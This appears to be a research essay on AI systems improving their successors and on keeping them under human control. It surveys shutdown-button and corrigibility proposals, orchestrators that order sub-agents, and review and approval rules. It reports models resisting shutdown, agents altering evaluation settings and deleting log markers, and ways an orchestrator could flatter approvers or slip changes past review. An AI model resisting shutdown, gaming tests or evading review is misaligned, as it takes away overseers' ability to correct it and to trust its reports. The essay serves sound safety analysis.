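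### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence on November 22. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage that produces a base model, and loss measures how badly that model predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, and N is the number of pieces. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time.

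*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) gives METR's interpretation of the data, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity improved by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

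The sevenfold figure isn't comparable with METR's twofold figure for Anthropic, since nobody has a fixed way to convert loss into success on tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2's loss was little different from that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older. OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later stages of training, which loss doesn't measure. Because loss had changed so little, any renewed progress in pretraining looks steep by comparison. Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test text.

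The data also don't identify who or what made the improvements. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) suggests that AI may have had little to do with them. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model that Greg Brockman, one of its founders, described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. The improvements would then have come from ordinary human work and unused computing capacity taking effect together. The bend in METR's plot is in about the right place for this explanation. METR's fitted line falls by about 0.17 between early 2024 and mid-November 2026. Spread evenly over that period, the fall is about 0.06 a year, less than three times the old rate. Delay could therefore account for much of the apparent jump, and gw argues that METR should have treated it as the default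 explanation.

METR has since looked into why two capability indexes don't show the break in trend that OpenAI's loss does. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative answer, that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Anthropic released its own loss curve on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A model needs those abilities to work on its successor.

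### An open loop or a closing one

One can read all this as an open loop. People at both laboratories choose the problems, and at OpenAI they explicitly keep the decision to scale, pause or deploy. No published account describes a Claude or GPT model that can put its own successor into service. In the formal models, an agent's action includes the policy that will act next, whereas here a model's work is closer to a proposal that people can refuse. Kaplan writes that Anthropic must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and OpenAI says its planned automated researcher will work under human supervision.

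On the other reading, people's decisions depend on what the models show them. A research director might have to choose one project to scale up after models have run 300 experiments, discarded 290 and written a page on each of the remaining ten. The director still makes the choice, and may choose well, but only from options the models selected and with their summaries as a guide. AISI notes that as AI systems take over more of the work, each generation of models has more influence on its successor. One Anthropic employee describes realizing, on days when everything breaks, that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors.

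These readings are compatible, because one is about authority and the other about information. The published evidence supports the first reading for research priorities and release, and the second for much of the work in between. A person's veto is a weaker check if every fact that might prompt it comes from the system under review. The director could rely less on that system by having people read the original records of 30 of the 290 discarded experiments, picked at random. If the models had wrongly discarded 5% of the 290, the sample would include at least one such mistake about 80% of the time. The readers would also have to recognize the mistake, which gets harder as the research moves beyond what they could have done themselves.

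Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year, and presents this as evidence that Claude's code works. Staff would also step in less often if they were checking less carefully. A laboratory could test for this by planting known errors in the models' work and counting how many its reviewers catch. If they catch 40 of 50 planted errors in both years, fewer corrections mean better work. If they catch only 20 in the second year, their checking has become less effective, whether or not the work has improved. Anthropic's June figures don't include such a count.

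## The 2015 corrigibility proposal and the systems an agent builds

A laboratory's decision to stop a model takes full effect only if everything the model has set running stops too. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or helps with outside correction. It lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or creates new systems.

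Most goals work against this, because an agent usually achieves more of whatever it aims at if it keeps running. To study the conflict in a small setting, Soares and colleagues imagined an agent with a shutdown button. They looked for a utility function that would meet five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
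3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make someone else press it.
4. It has an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In every other respect, it does its ordinary job as well as it can.

The requirement about sub-agents and successors matters most for an orchestrator. If an orchestrator runs a support desk, pressing its shutdown button achieves little if the orchestrator stops but a worker it ordered last month keeps paying refunds. A successor may also have no working button, even if it keeps the old goal.

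### Making a shutdown worth nothing

Let Uₙ be the score for the agent's normal job and Uₛ the score for shutting down properly. An agent that receives Uₙ when nobody presses the shutdown button and Uₛ when somebody does will steer toward whichever case scores higher. If shutting down scores too low, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If it scores too high, the agent may misbehave on purpose so that people press it. The programmers could make the two cases equal at the start, but they would stop being equal once the agent's prospects changed, for example if it won a lottery.

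Armstrong, who also co-wrote the 2015 paper, had already proposed a way to keep the balance in his 2010 paper, *Utility indifference*. He imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first hint of betrayal. The system would have a strong reason to take control of the detonator or the guard, unless it was indifferent to the outcome.

In the 2015 version, the agent takes an action a, somebody presses the button or nobody does, and the agent then acts once more. Its payoff is

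U = Uₙ if nobody presses the button

U = Uₛ + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[Uₙ | no press, a] − E[Uₛ | press, a]

where E is the expected value after action a. The first part of f pays the agent what it would have expected to earn if nobody had pressed the button. The second part takes away what it expects to earn from the shutdown. Both cases are then worth E[Uₙ | no press, a] on average, so the agent won't pay anything, however little, to make a shutdown more or less likely. It still shuts down when somebody presses the button, because f is fixed by then and only Uₛ is left to maximize.

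Arbital's encyclopedia-style page *Utility indifference* includes the further aim that the AI should want to keep the switch working even when it can modify itself. The formula above doesn't achieve that.

### A cheaper worker that ignores the signal

Suppose the support desk's orchestrator needs a worker to pay refunds for a month, a job worth 100 points. One supplier charges 10 points for a worker that halts at the stop signal. Another charges 9 points for one that does the job equally well but ignores the signal. There is a 10% chance that someone will press the button. In that case, the shutdown score Uₛ is 0 if everything halts and −1,000 if refunds keep going out.

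| | Obedient worker | Cheaper worker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal score, if nobody presses | 90 | 91 |
| Shutdown score, if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Adjustment f | 90 | 1,091 |
| Payoff after a press, with the adjustment | 90 | 91 |
| Expected payoff with the adjustment | 90 | 91 |
| Expected payoff without the adjustment | 81 | −18.1 |

The indifferent orchestrator orders the cheaper worker. The penalty of 1,000 points has no effect because f grows by the same amount. If the penalty were a million points, the cheaper worker would still be worth 91. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the saving and however large the penalty on the shutdown score. Their own example is an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site and won't spend anything to make the machines halt when someone presses the button. The result also applies to a new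 version of the orchestrator itself.

Without the adjustment, the orchestrator would choose the obedient worker but also interfere with the button. Suppose it could spend 5 points on persuading people that all is well, which would cut the chance of a press from 10% to 1%. Its expected payoff would rise from 81 to about 84. With the adjustment, the same spending would lower the payoff from 90 to 85. The adjustment therefore protects the button, but it also makes the worker's obedience worthless to the orchestrator. Soares and colleagues trace this to a tension between two of their requirements. An agent that acts exactly like an ordinary maximizer until someone presses the button has no reason to prepare for that moment.

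The agent may also build things that press the button. In another of the paper's examples, an agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent can also build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the formula values this plan at 10. At the desk, the arm might be a monitoring component that shuts everything down after a bad month, which could easily pass for a sensible precaution. A rule requiring components to obey stop signals wouldn't catch the monitor, because it could obey every one.

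*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) developed this approach into a safety layer whose key parts the agent has an incentive to protect. The proofs cover a large set of non-hostile environments, but outside forces in a hostile environment may be strong enough to break the layer.

### Obedience as a condition of the order

Suppose instead that the desk's ordering system accepts only workers that have halted in a stop test. The orchestrator can no longer order the cheaper worker, so it takes the obedient one and earns 90. Its payoff formula hasn't changed, but the company gives up one point to be able to stop its refunds. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance, but sets aside the requirement about created systems. The tax here is about 1%, though a supplier with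 few competitors might charge far more for an obedient worker.

A fixed test also limits the resources the orchestrator uses to ensure obedience, because it gains nothing by checking a worker again once the worker has passed. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent ordered to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

However, the condition removes an option without removing the incentive. Any worker that passes the test and works like the cheaper one is still worth up to one point more. For example, a worker might halt on command but send the bank the next day's refunds every evening. The orchestrator will order such a design if finding it takes 0.2 points, which leaves the order worth 90.8, but not if finding it takes 2. Soares and colleagues distrust restraints for this reason, and would rather build an agent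 that has no motive to look for ways around them.

Indifference at least limits what the orchestrator can gain by evading the condition to the one-point saving. Without the adjustment, the orchestrator would gain 9 points, the difference between 90 and 81, by making sure that nobody ever pressed the button. A fixed condition and an indifferent payoff therefore work better together than either does alone, as long as no order can change the condition.

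The people who write the stop test also have to define halting. A refund worker should probably finish a half-made payment. An agent running a building site could endanger people nearby if it immediately gave up control of its machinery.

The wording of the instructions also matters, as in other acceptance tests. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues warned 13 models, partway through a list of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. Newer models have replaced all of these, but a supplier could still sell a worker that obeys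 one wording of the shutdown signal and not another.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, puts the condition back into the payoff as a penalty that no gain can outweigh. If the orchestrator's choices can change its score by at most 200 points, a penalty of 201 for creating an uncorrectable agent lowers the score for choosing the cheaper worker from 91 to −110. No adjustment cancels this penalty, because it applies whether or not anybody presses the button. Hudson proves that the resulting goal passes correctability on to every later generation, but the proof assumes a known list of the actions that create uncorrectable agents, and the paper does not attempt to define that list. A basic version of the method, applied through prompts, cut the rate at which language models disabled a monitor from 73% to 1%. Hudson's experiments did not include agents creating other agents.

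### Agents that are neutral about how long they run

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) avoids the need for an exact balance between running and stopping. In standard theory, if an agent is equally content with a short run and a long one, any improvement to the long run makes the agent prefer it. But preferences can also have gaps, where a small improvement to one option doesn't make the agent prefer it to the other. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still choose at random when the mint has chocolate chips, even though they always take mint with chips over plain mint. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, and to choose at random between runs that end in shutdown at different times.

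With some further assumptions, such an agent is "neutral", meaning that it never gives up something it values merely to make one shutdown time more likely than another. For example, suppose an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow a shutdown or resist it. If it allows the shutdown, it has a 90% chance of stopping early with 1 paperclip and a 10% chance of stopping late with 3. Resisting uses up one paperclip, which leaves 0 or 2, but raises the chance of stopping late to 90%. An ordinary maximizer resists, because 1.8 paperclips on average is better than 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. It allows the shutdown, because that leaves it with more paperclips whether it stops early (1 against 0) or late (3 against 2).

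At the support desk, the same comparison leads the orchestrator to choose the wrong worker. Suppose the orchestrator will shut down after either one month or two, and each worker has a one-off price. The obedient worker yields 90 points after one month or 190 after two, while the cheaper one yields 91 or 191. The cheaper worker yields more in both cases, so a neutral orchestrator must choose it. The length of a run depends only on when the orchestrator itself shuts down, and the cheaper worker doesn't delay that.

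Thornley deliberately aims only for shutdown, not full corrigibility, but does discuss the agents that an agent creates. Thornley argues that copies of a neutral agent will also be neutral, and that to make a capable agent that isn't neutral, the original would probably have to train one, which would be difficult and easy for people to notice. This argument is good for sub-agents that run on the orchestrator's own model with new instructions. It is weaker for an orchestrator that orders from development services, because somebody else does the training, and a refund program that ignores stop signals is simpler to write than one that obeys them.

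Neutral agents can also be reckless. One that wants to increase its user's bank balance will steal $2 rather than earn $1, even if the theft makes an early shutdown almost certain. Thornley notes that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about theft. But if the agent is an orchestrator and its reckless choice was to order a worker that no one can stop, shutting down the orchestrator leaves the worker running.

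The retraining could help. If the orchestrator learned to count a disobedient worker as 5 points worse at every length, the cheaper worker would yield 86 or 186 and the orchestrator would not choose it. An indifferent orchestrator would make the same choice if the 5 points were deducted from its normal score instead of its shutdown score. In both cases, safety would depend on whether the orchestrator had learned what counts as disobedience. Thornley proposed neutrality partly because complex aims like that are hard to train reliably.

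Neutral agents may even build something to resist shutdown for them. In one of Thornley's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent can earn a further $3 later, but if it can, people will probably shut it down before it collects. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown if the coin lands well, raising the agent's chance of collecting in that case from 20% to 80%. If shutdown comes early, the agent makes $2 with or without the robot. If it comes late, the agent makes an average of $3.33 with the robot and $2.50 without. A neutral agent would therefore build the robot if it were free. If the agent values a dollar equally whether shutdown comes early or late, it would pay up to about 42 cents. Thornley expects such arrangements to require enough resources that they seldom matter in practice, but an orchestrator that already has a development service may need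 few resources to make them.

The gaps in an agent's preferences also may not last. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with such gaps tend to modify themselves, or make commitments, in ways that fill them. An orchestrator could do this by ordering a successor without gaps. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers theorems against their claim that gaps lead agents into clearly worse choices, and Thornley adds that an agent can avoid such choices by making a plan and sticking to it. These replies show that an agent doesn't have to fill the gaps, but a trained agent still might. The training method worked well when Thornley and co-authors tested it on simple reinforcement-learning agents.

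### Ranked objectives and agents that spawn others

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining gaps in preferences with strictly ranked goals, where no amount of a lower goal makes up for losing a higher one. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, relies on ranking. An agent receives five separate scores for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task, in that order of importance. It maximizes

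U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

with weights far enough apart that the task can't outweigh the safety scores. If the task score runs from −1 to 1 and any irreversible effect scores −1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough. Acting without approval changes the first score from 1 to −1, which costs 14 points. Even if this improved truthfulness, reversibility and the task by as much as possible, it would gain back only 13.

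These scores don't by themselves rule out the cheaper refund worker. The orchestrator can propose either order, wait for approval and say truthfully what the worker costs. Its own off switch works in both cases. The two workers may get different reversibility scores, but only if the designers included the worker's switch in what the score measures. Otherwise the choice depends on the task score, which is higher for the cheaper worker. A person could refuse the order, but Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can still leave out crucial information.

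Nayebi's protection comes from the definition of "spawn", the action that creates a sub-agent. Every spawned sub-agent inherits the five scores unchanged, so an orchestrator can't spawn a worker that lacks them. Nayebi assumes this fixed condition on orders in the proof rather than deriving it from the payoff. The condition doesn't cover components that arrive in other ways, such as a worker bought from a supplier or a saved script that runs every night. A simple refund program also has no scores to inherit.

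Nayebi also proves an upper bound on the chance that an agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, even if it has learned the scores imperfectly. The bound suits short assignments better than long ones. Let γ be the value of a reward one round later compared with the same reward now. Nayebi's conditions hold only for γ below one third at best, unless designers cap the rewards. In fact the limit appears to be lower. The safety margin for reversibility is at most α₄, and it has to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. That sum is more than 4α₄, so γ must be below one ninth. Errors in the learned scores also count for more as the assignment gets longer, because the bound multiplies them by

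1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …

with one term per round. If designers cap the rewards and γ is one half, this factor is 1,023 after ten rounds and over a million after twenty.

Nayebi proves that no program can always determine whether a component that someone has altered or built elsewhere will ever break the rules. Moser and colleagues found a similar limit for acceptance gates. A program can check behaviour over a fixed number of steps by running the component many times in simulation, but a worker that obeys for 1,000 steps and then stops will pass a 1,000-step check. The check in Nayebi's proof also accepts any component with an estimated violation rate below a quarter, so it would usually pass a worker that ignores the stop signal one time in ten. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the desk would need about 300 stop tests without a failure, in conditions like those in which somebody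 would really press the button.

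## Rules on who may order, test and install a component

A company that runs 300 stop tests on every new refund worker limits what its orchestrator may install, but the tests take time, and the delay becomes harder to accept as development speeds up. In 2019 Drexler argued that speed and supervision needn't conflict, because people can be involved in three ways. Participation means acting inside the development loop, for example by approving each component before it goes into use. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching information flows, spending and the abilities of finished components, so that people can intervene. Participation can slow the loop, but Drexler concluded that guidance and monitoring don't have to, because they take place outside it.

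Drexler made this claim only for basic research on things like algorithms and training methods, which affects nobody until someone builds an application with the results. Applications act on the world directly, and he expected people to be heavily involved in developing them. But an orchestrator that can install what it orders removes the gap between research and application. If the support desk's development service finds a better training method on Monday and the orchestrator uses it that night to retrain the translator and the grader, the research will affect customers by Tuesday morning.

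A monitor who can only raise an alarm doesn't delay installation, but a faulty component may be in use for days before anyone reads the alarm. If the monitor can hold a component back until a check is complete, installation has to wait and the monitor becomes part of the loop. Monitoring from outside the loop therefore works only where it is acceptable to find a fault after installation.

### When review falls behind

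Some of the best evidence on the burden of participation comes from ordinary software development. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they merged each month. They roughly reached the target ten months later, when about 90% of the changes were labeled as AI-written.

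The number of changes grew 3.1-fold over the same period, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of changes per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%. People reviewed more than twice as many changes in April 2026 as in early 2025, but the number of changes with no human reviewer rose ninefold.

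The share of changes that received a written comment from a person also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

None of this visibly damaged the software. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. Developers also can't reverse a faulty change until somebody notices the fault, which is less likely when fewer people look.

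The study supports Drexler on one point, that participation takes time. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. But the company responded by moving review work to machines, not by moving its people into monitoring. Its official measure of success, the number of merged changes, reflected the doubling but not any change in who was checking, so people guided by that number alone could miss how the process had changed.

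This was one company, unusually keen on AI, and its developers were changing code rather than ordering components. But others report the same pressure. Anthropic has called human review a bottleneck, and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of practitioners' writing on the subject, catalogues posts in which they blame AI for longer review queues. These are opinions, but they are consistent with the measurements.

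If people can't check everything, the rules have to determine which steps of a commission are decided by someone or something outside the loop.

### Separate powers to propose, approve and install

Accountants have long preferred that the person who orders goods doesn't also sign the cheque. The support desk could separate duties in the same way. The orchestrator could propose a new translator, an approver outside its control could accept or refuse the order, and a small program could install only what the approver had accepted. The orchestrator would still decide what to ask for.

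The division fails if approval becomes a habit, as the silent approvals at He and colleagues' company suggest it can. It also fails if the installer receives a different version from the one approved. For example, the development service might retrain the translator after approval to fix a last fault, then deliver a version that nobody has approved. The approval has to apply to one exact file, which the installer can recognize by a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents.

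Companies already use similar checks against thieves and dishonest staff. Anthropic (2026) lists several security controls as plans from October 2024, including computers that run only approved software, records of where each software package came from, and access to model weights that requires authorization from more than one person. A support desk could use the same techniques to refuse a component that arrived through an unapproved route.

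Persuasion is harder to guard against. Suppose a new translator would be worth 10 points to the desk. A plain description would win approval half the time, for an expected 5 points, and a flattering one 90% of the time, for an expected 9. An orchestrator that maximizes its expected points will therefore flatter. Drexler's remedy, proposed for AI advisers in general, is to score advice by what would happen if the client accepted it. Both descriptions then score 10, so the orchestrator gains nothing by making acceptance more likely.

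An orchestrator that isn't scored on whether its orders are approved has no incentive to write clear proposals, so someone still has to specify the facts that every proposal must contain. This remedy for flattery also stops working if the company tries several orchestrators and keeps the one that gets the most orders approved, because flattery would then survive through selection even though no orchestrator's score rewards it. Drexler expected competition among AI developers to have this effect, just as competition for readers favours news that attracts attention over news that is true.

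### Tests and goals the orchestrator can't edit

An orchestrator that doesn't control the evaluator can't decide on its own whether a component passes testing, and a goal it can't change limits what it can count as a shortfall. According to OpenAI, in July 2026 some of its agents changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code on the company's own research computers.

Permission to change a test should be controlled separately from permission to read it. If the support desk's orchestrator can't write to the evaluator's settings, it can't lower the pass mark from 88 to 80, but if it can read the grading code, it can still order a translator that exploits quirks in the code instead of serving customers. The evidence the evaluator uses also needs protection. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent deleted the log markers that a check relied on. The desk's evaluator should therefore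 get customers' messages directly from the mail server rather than from case records that the orchestrator writes.

Even a perfectly locked test can become outdated. Suppose the company starts selling ovens, which soon account for 20% of Portuguese messages, while the test still covers only dishwashers and fridges. A translator that gets 90% of the old kinds of message right and every oven message wrong will pass the test with 90%, but will get only 72% of real messages right. Somebody outside the loop has to update the test regularly, using messages that the orchestrator didn't select.

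A locked goal has the same weakness, because if the desk's goal was badly written, the mistake remains until a person changes it. The lock should therefore prevent the orchestrator from changing the goal while letting authorized people do so. If a company also has the orchestrator manage staff accounts, the orchestrator could get around the lock by giving itself an authorized person's access.

### Budgets and bounds on each order

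Drexler observed that engineers usually describe a system's objectives by their purpose, scope of action, allocated resources and permissible side effects. An order for a translator could do the same. The translator's purpose is to translate support messages between Portuguese and English. It may read those messages and return text, but it may not open a network connection. The development service may use up to 40 hours of processor time to build it, and it may not do worse in Spanish than the current translator. If people or a fixed program set these limits, part of writing the order stays outside the orchestrator's control, and the resource limit keeps part of the building step outside its control too.

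A limit on the loss from each order doesn't limit the total loss over many orders. Since test scores vary a little, the desk would probably have to accept a small loss in Spanish for each order, say one percentage point. If the test compares each new translator with the last one, twelve monthly orders can lower the Spanish pass rate from 90 to 78 percent without any order breaking the rule. Comparing every candidate with the same reference version would limit the total loss to one point.

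A budget fails in a different way, because an order's cost is a poor guide to what the order can do. Retraining a translator uses many hours of processor time, but changing who may edit the pass mark uses none, so even a budget of zero wouldn't prevent that change. If training becomes three times cheaper, the same monthly budget also buys three times as many new components, but the company has no more reviewers than before. A limit on the number of orders is more useful than a limit on spending when reviewers' attention is the scarce resource.

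The desk should also keep separate allowances for building and testing. If the 40 hours had to cover both, each hour saved on testing would leave another hour for training, so the orchestrator would always have a reason to test less. The accounts should also include each component's running costs, since a cheap component can call on expensive services every time it answers a customer.

### Stored versions and what they can't restore

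If the installer keeps the old translator, people can restore it when the new one turns out badly, so use of the new one remains provisional. Keeping the old version also makes late monitoring more tolerable, because a fault discovered after the replacement does less harm if people can switch back.

Suppose the desk installs a faulty translator on the first of the month and discovers the fault on the thirtieth, after retraining the grader on the translator's replies. Restoring the old translator doesn't undo what the grader learned from the bad replies, and the old translator may then fail the grader's tests. The desk needs a record of which components learned from which others, and ideally a saved copy of the whole system from the same date.

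Restoring an earlier version of a component doesn't recover refunds the company has paid or repair a dishwasher a customer took apart on bad advice. When a component's actions can't be reversed, keeping a stored version is a poor substitute for testing the new one before installation. As a precaution, a new refund worker could propose payments for a week while the old worker makes the actual ones.

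It also matters who controls the archive of old versions. An orchestrator that can delete old versions to save storage can make its changes permanent, and one that has sole authority to restore them may never undo a replacement it made. People should also practise restoring old versions, because after six months of other changes, last spring's translator may no longer be able to read the product catalogue.

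### Independent suppliers and critics

Ordering from several suppliers and having separate critics review the candidates keeps parts of building and testing outside the orchestrator's control, if it doesn't choose or pay the suppliers and critics. Drexler thought AI critics could keep up with AI developers, because people could apply comparable AI abilities to both jobs. Critics could look for dangerous goals while a system is in development, then monitor its plans and actions in use, and warn people or intervene.

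Critics can fail together without colluding, because two that run on the same foundation model may overlook the same faults. The usual worry is instead that critics might collude with the systems they review. Drexler replied that deceptive collusion among such systems would need peculiar and fragile conditions, but even if he's right, critics could still miss the same faults.

A company can measure this by planting faults in candidate components and recording which ones each critic misses. Suppose it plants 100 faults and each of two critics misses 20. If their mistakes were unrelated, about four faults would get past both. If 15 get past both, the second critic has caught only five of the 20 that the first missed, or 25%, although it catches 80% overall. Replacing it with a critic that misses more faults overall, but fewer of those the first misses, could make the pair better.

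Suppliers can have similar incentives as well as similar base models. If the purchasing desk always buys from the supplier with the most convincing presentation, all the suppliers will learn to make convincing presentations.

### Orders that change the rules

Each of these limits depends on a setting, such as a list of permissions, a budget or the address from which the evaluator collects its evidence. An order that can change the setting can remove the limit. So the most important rule is that no order may alter the orchestrator, the evaluator or anyone's permissions without outside approval. At the deepest of the four depths of change, installation therefore requires that approval, whatever the orchestrator decides about the other steps.

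The rule lets the desk improve its ordinary components quickly and requires human involvement only where a change could weaken people's control. It also involves people at a point where Drexler's scheme didn't particularly call for them. He held that basic AI research needs only minimal oversight for safety, but that research produces better development services, which shape every component built afterward.

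The company can only apply the rule to orders it recognizes as deep, and an order can change the evaluator without mentioning it. An order for new practice messages looks routine, but if the desk uses those messages next month to train its grading model, the order will have affected how that model grades replies. A tool that tidies up case records looks harmless but can change what the evaluator reads. A new component might also send instructions to other components, which makes it a small orchestrator even if the order doesn't call it one.

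### Two hundred orders and twenty reviews

Suppose the support desk has grown and now places 200 orders a day, but its staff can properly review only 20. If every order had to wait for approval, the queue would grow by 180 a day, and after ten days the staff would have a 90-day backlog. The loop would run at a tenth of its speed. To maintain its full speed, the desk would have to install 180 components a day that nobody has reviewed.

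Suppose also that five of the 200 orders are bad, and that a reviewer who reads a bad order always recognizes it. If the staff pick 20 orders at random, the chance that they catch at least one of the five is

1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 × 176/196) ≈ 41%

On average, they stop 0.5 bad orders a day and let 4.5 through. They would have to read 90 orders to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If they recognized only half of the bad orders they read, their chance of catching at least one would fall from 41% to about 23%.

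Random review works more as monitoring than as a gate, because it can reliably reveal a bad process while stopping few of its products. Over five days, the staff have a 93% chance of catching at least one bad order, which would give them reason to look harder at the service that built it. But by then about 22 other bad orders would have gone into use.

Now suppose 12 of the day's orders are deep orders, meaning they openly involve the orchestrator, the evaluator or their permissions. The staff could read all 12 and pick another eight at random from the remaining 188. The table shows the staff's chance of catching at least one bad order.

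| Where the five bad orders are | 20 read at random | All 12 deep orders and 8 others |
|---|---|---|
| Two are deep, three are ordinary | 41% | 100% |
| All five are ordinary | 41% | 20% |

In the first row, the targeted reviewers stop an average of 2.1 bad orders a day instead of 0.5 with the same amount of work, including the two that could have weakened every later check. In the second row, they do only half as well as reviewers who choose at random, because the 12 deep orders take up most of their day. If the bad orders include the routine-looking one for practice messages that will train the grader, the staff will probably miss it.

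The orchestrator's own description of an order is a poor basis for deciding whether the order is deep. A better test is whether the new component can write to anything the orchestrator or evaluator reads, or will supply training material for either. This test would catch the practice messages and the tool that tidies up case records. It might also raise the number of deep orders from 12 a day to 60, which is three times as many as the staff can read.

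The desk could then reduce the number of connections between its components, so that fewer orders qualify. It could also make fewer deep changes, perhaps by collecting all changes to the grader into one order a month. Either way, ordinary components keep changing as fast as before, but the system can change its own controls only as fast as people can review the changes, and it should be held to that speed.

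Drexler suggested a better way to use the remaining reviews. A model trained to predict what would concern people could trigger a request for human advice when it predicts concern but can't reliably predict whether they would approve. At the desk, such a model could choose six of the eight ordinary orders for review, and the other two could be picked at random in case the model misses some concerns. But once the model decides which orders people see, it is part of the evaluator, so any order that could change it is also deep.

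### What the AI companies have promised

Components commissioned inside the companies that develop the most capable models affect everyone else. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would otherwise have seen, automation is a plausible main cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

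Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If models normally became nine times better in a year by some measure of computing power and efficiency, doubling the pace would make them 81 times better, not 18. Anthropic says it means the progress of its models, not the productivity of its researchers.

For AI at this level, Anthropic plans what it calls "eyes on everything". It would keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from its published principles for Claude. It also plans to test its models' behaviour systematically. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must cover any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research and any other internal model whose risks significantly exceed those of earlier ones. If Anthropic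 finds between reports that an internal model poses such risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

This policy covers more than product releases, but it works through monitoring and decisions about whole models. Suppose Claude agents at Anthropic trained a small grading model and began using it to score other agents' work. The logs should record this, and a Risk Report might discuss it months later. The designated officer who approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models could choose to examine the grader before agents use it, but the policy doesn't require approval for each new grader. A loop that placed 200 orders a day would place 6,000 in the 30 days Anthropic allows itself for an analysis.

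Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including internal barriers, restrictions and code review that would leave AI models few opportunities for sabotage. It acknowledges that a model used throughout a company could influence both the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety, and it wants developers at this stage to consider whether AI systems have manipulated that evidence. But it doesn't commit to adopting these measures if its competitors don't. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's stock-market prospectus as saying that its core plan is to close the loop of recursive improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Such a plan would give the company good reason to resent a slow review.

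In an amended version of the same prospectus, filed in November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen current models do. Earlier that month, METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. In February, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a lower threshold in an earlier version of the policy, but warned that such judgements were becoming harder and more subjective.

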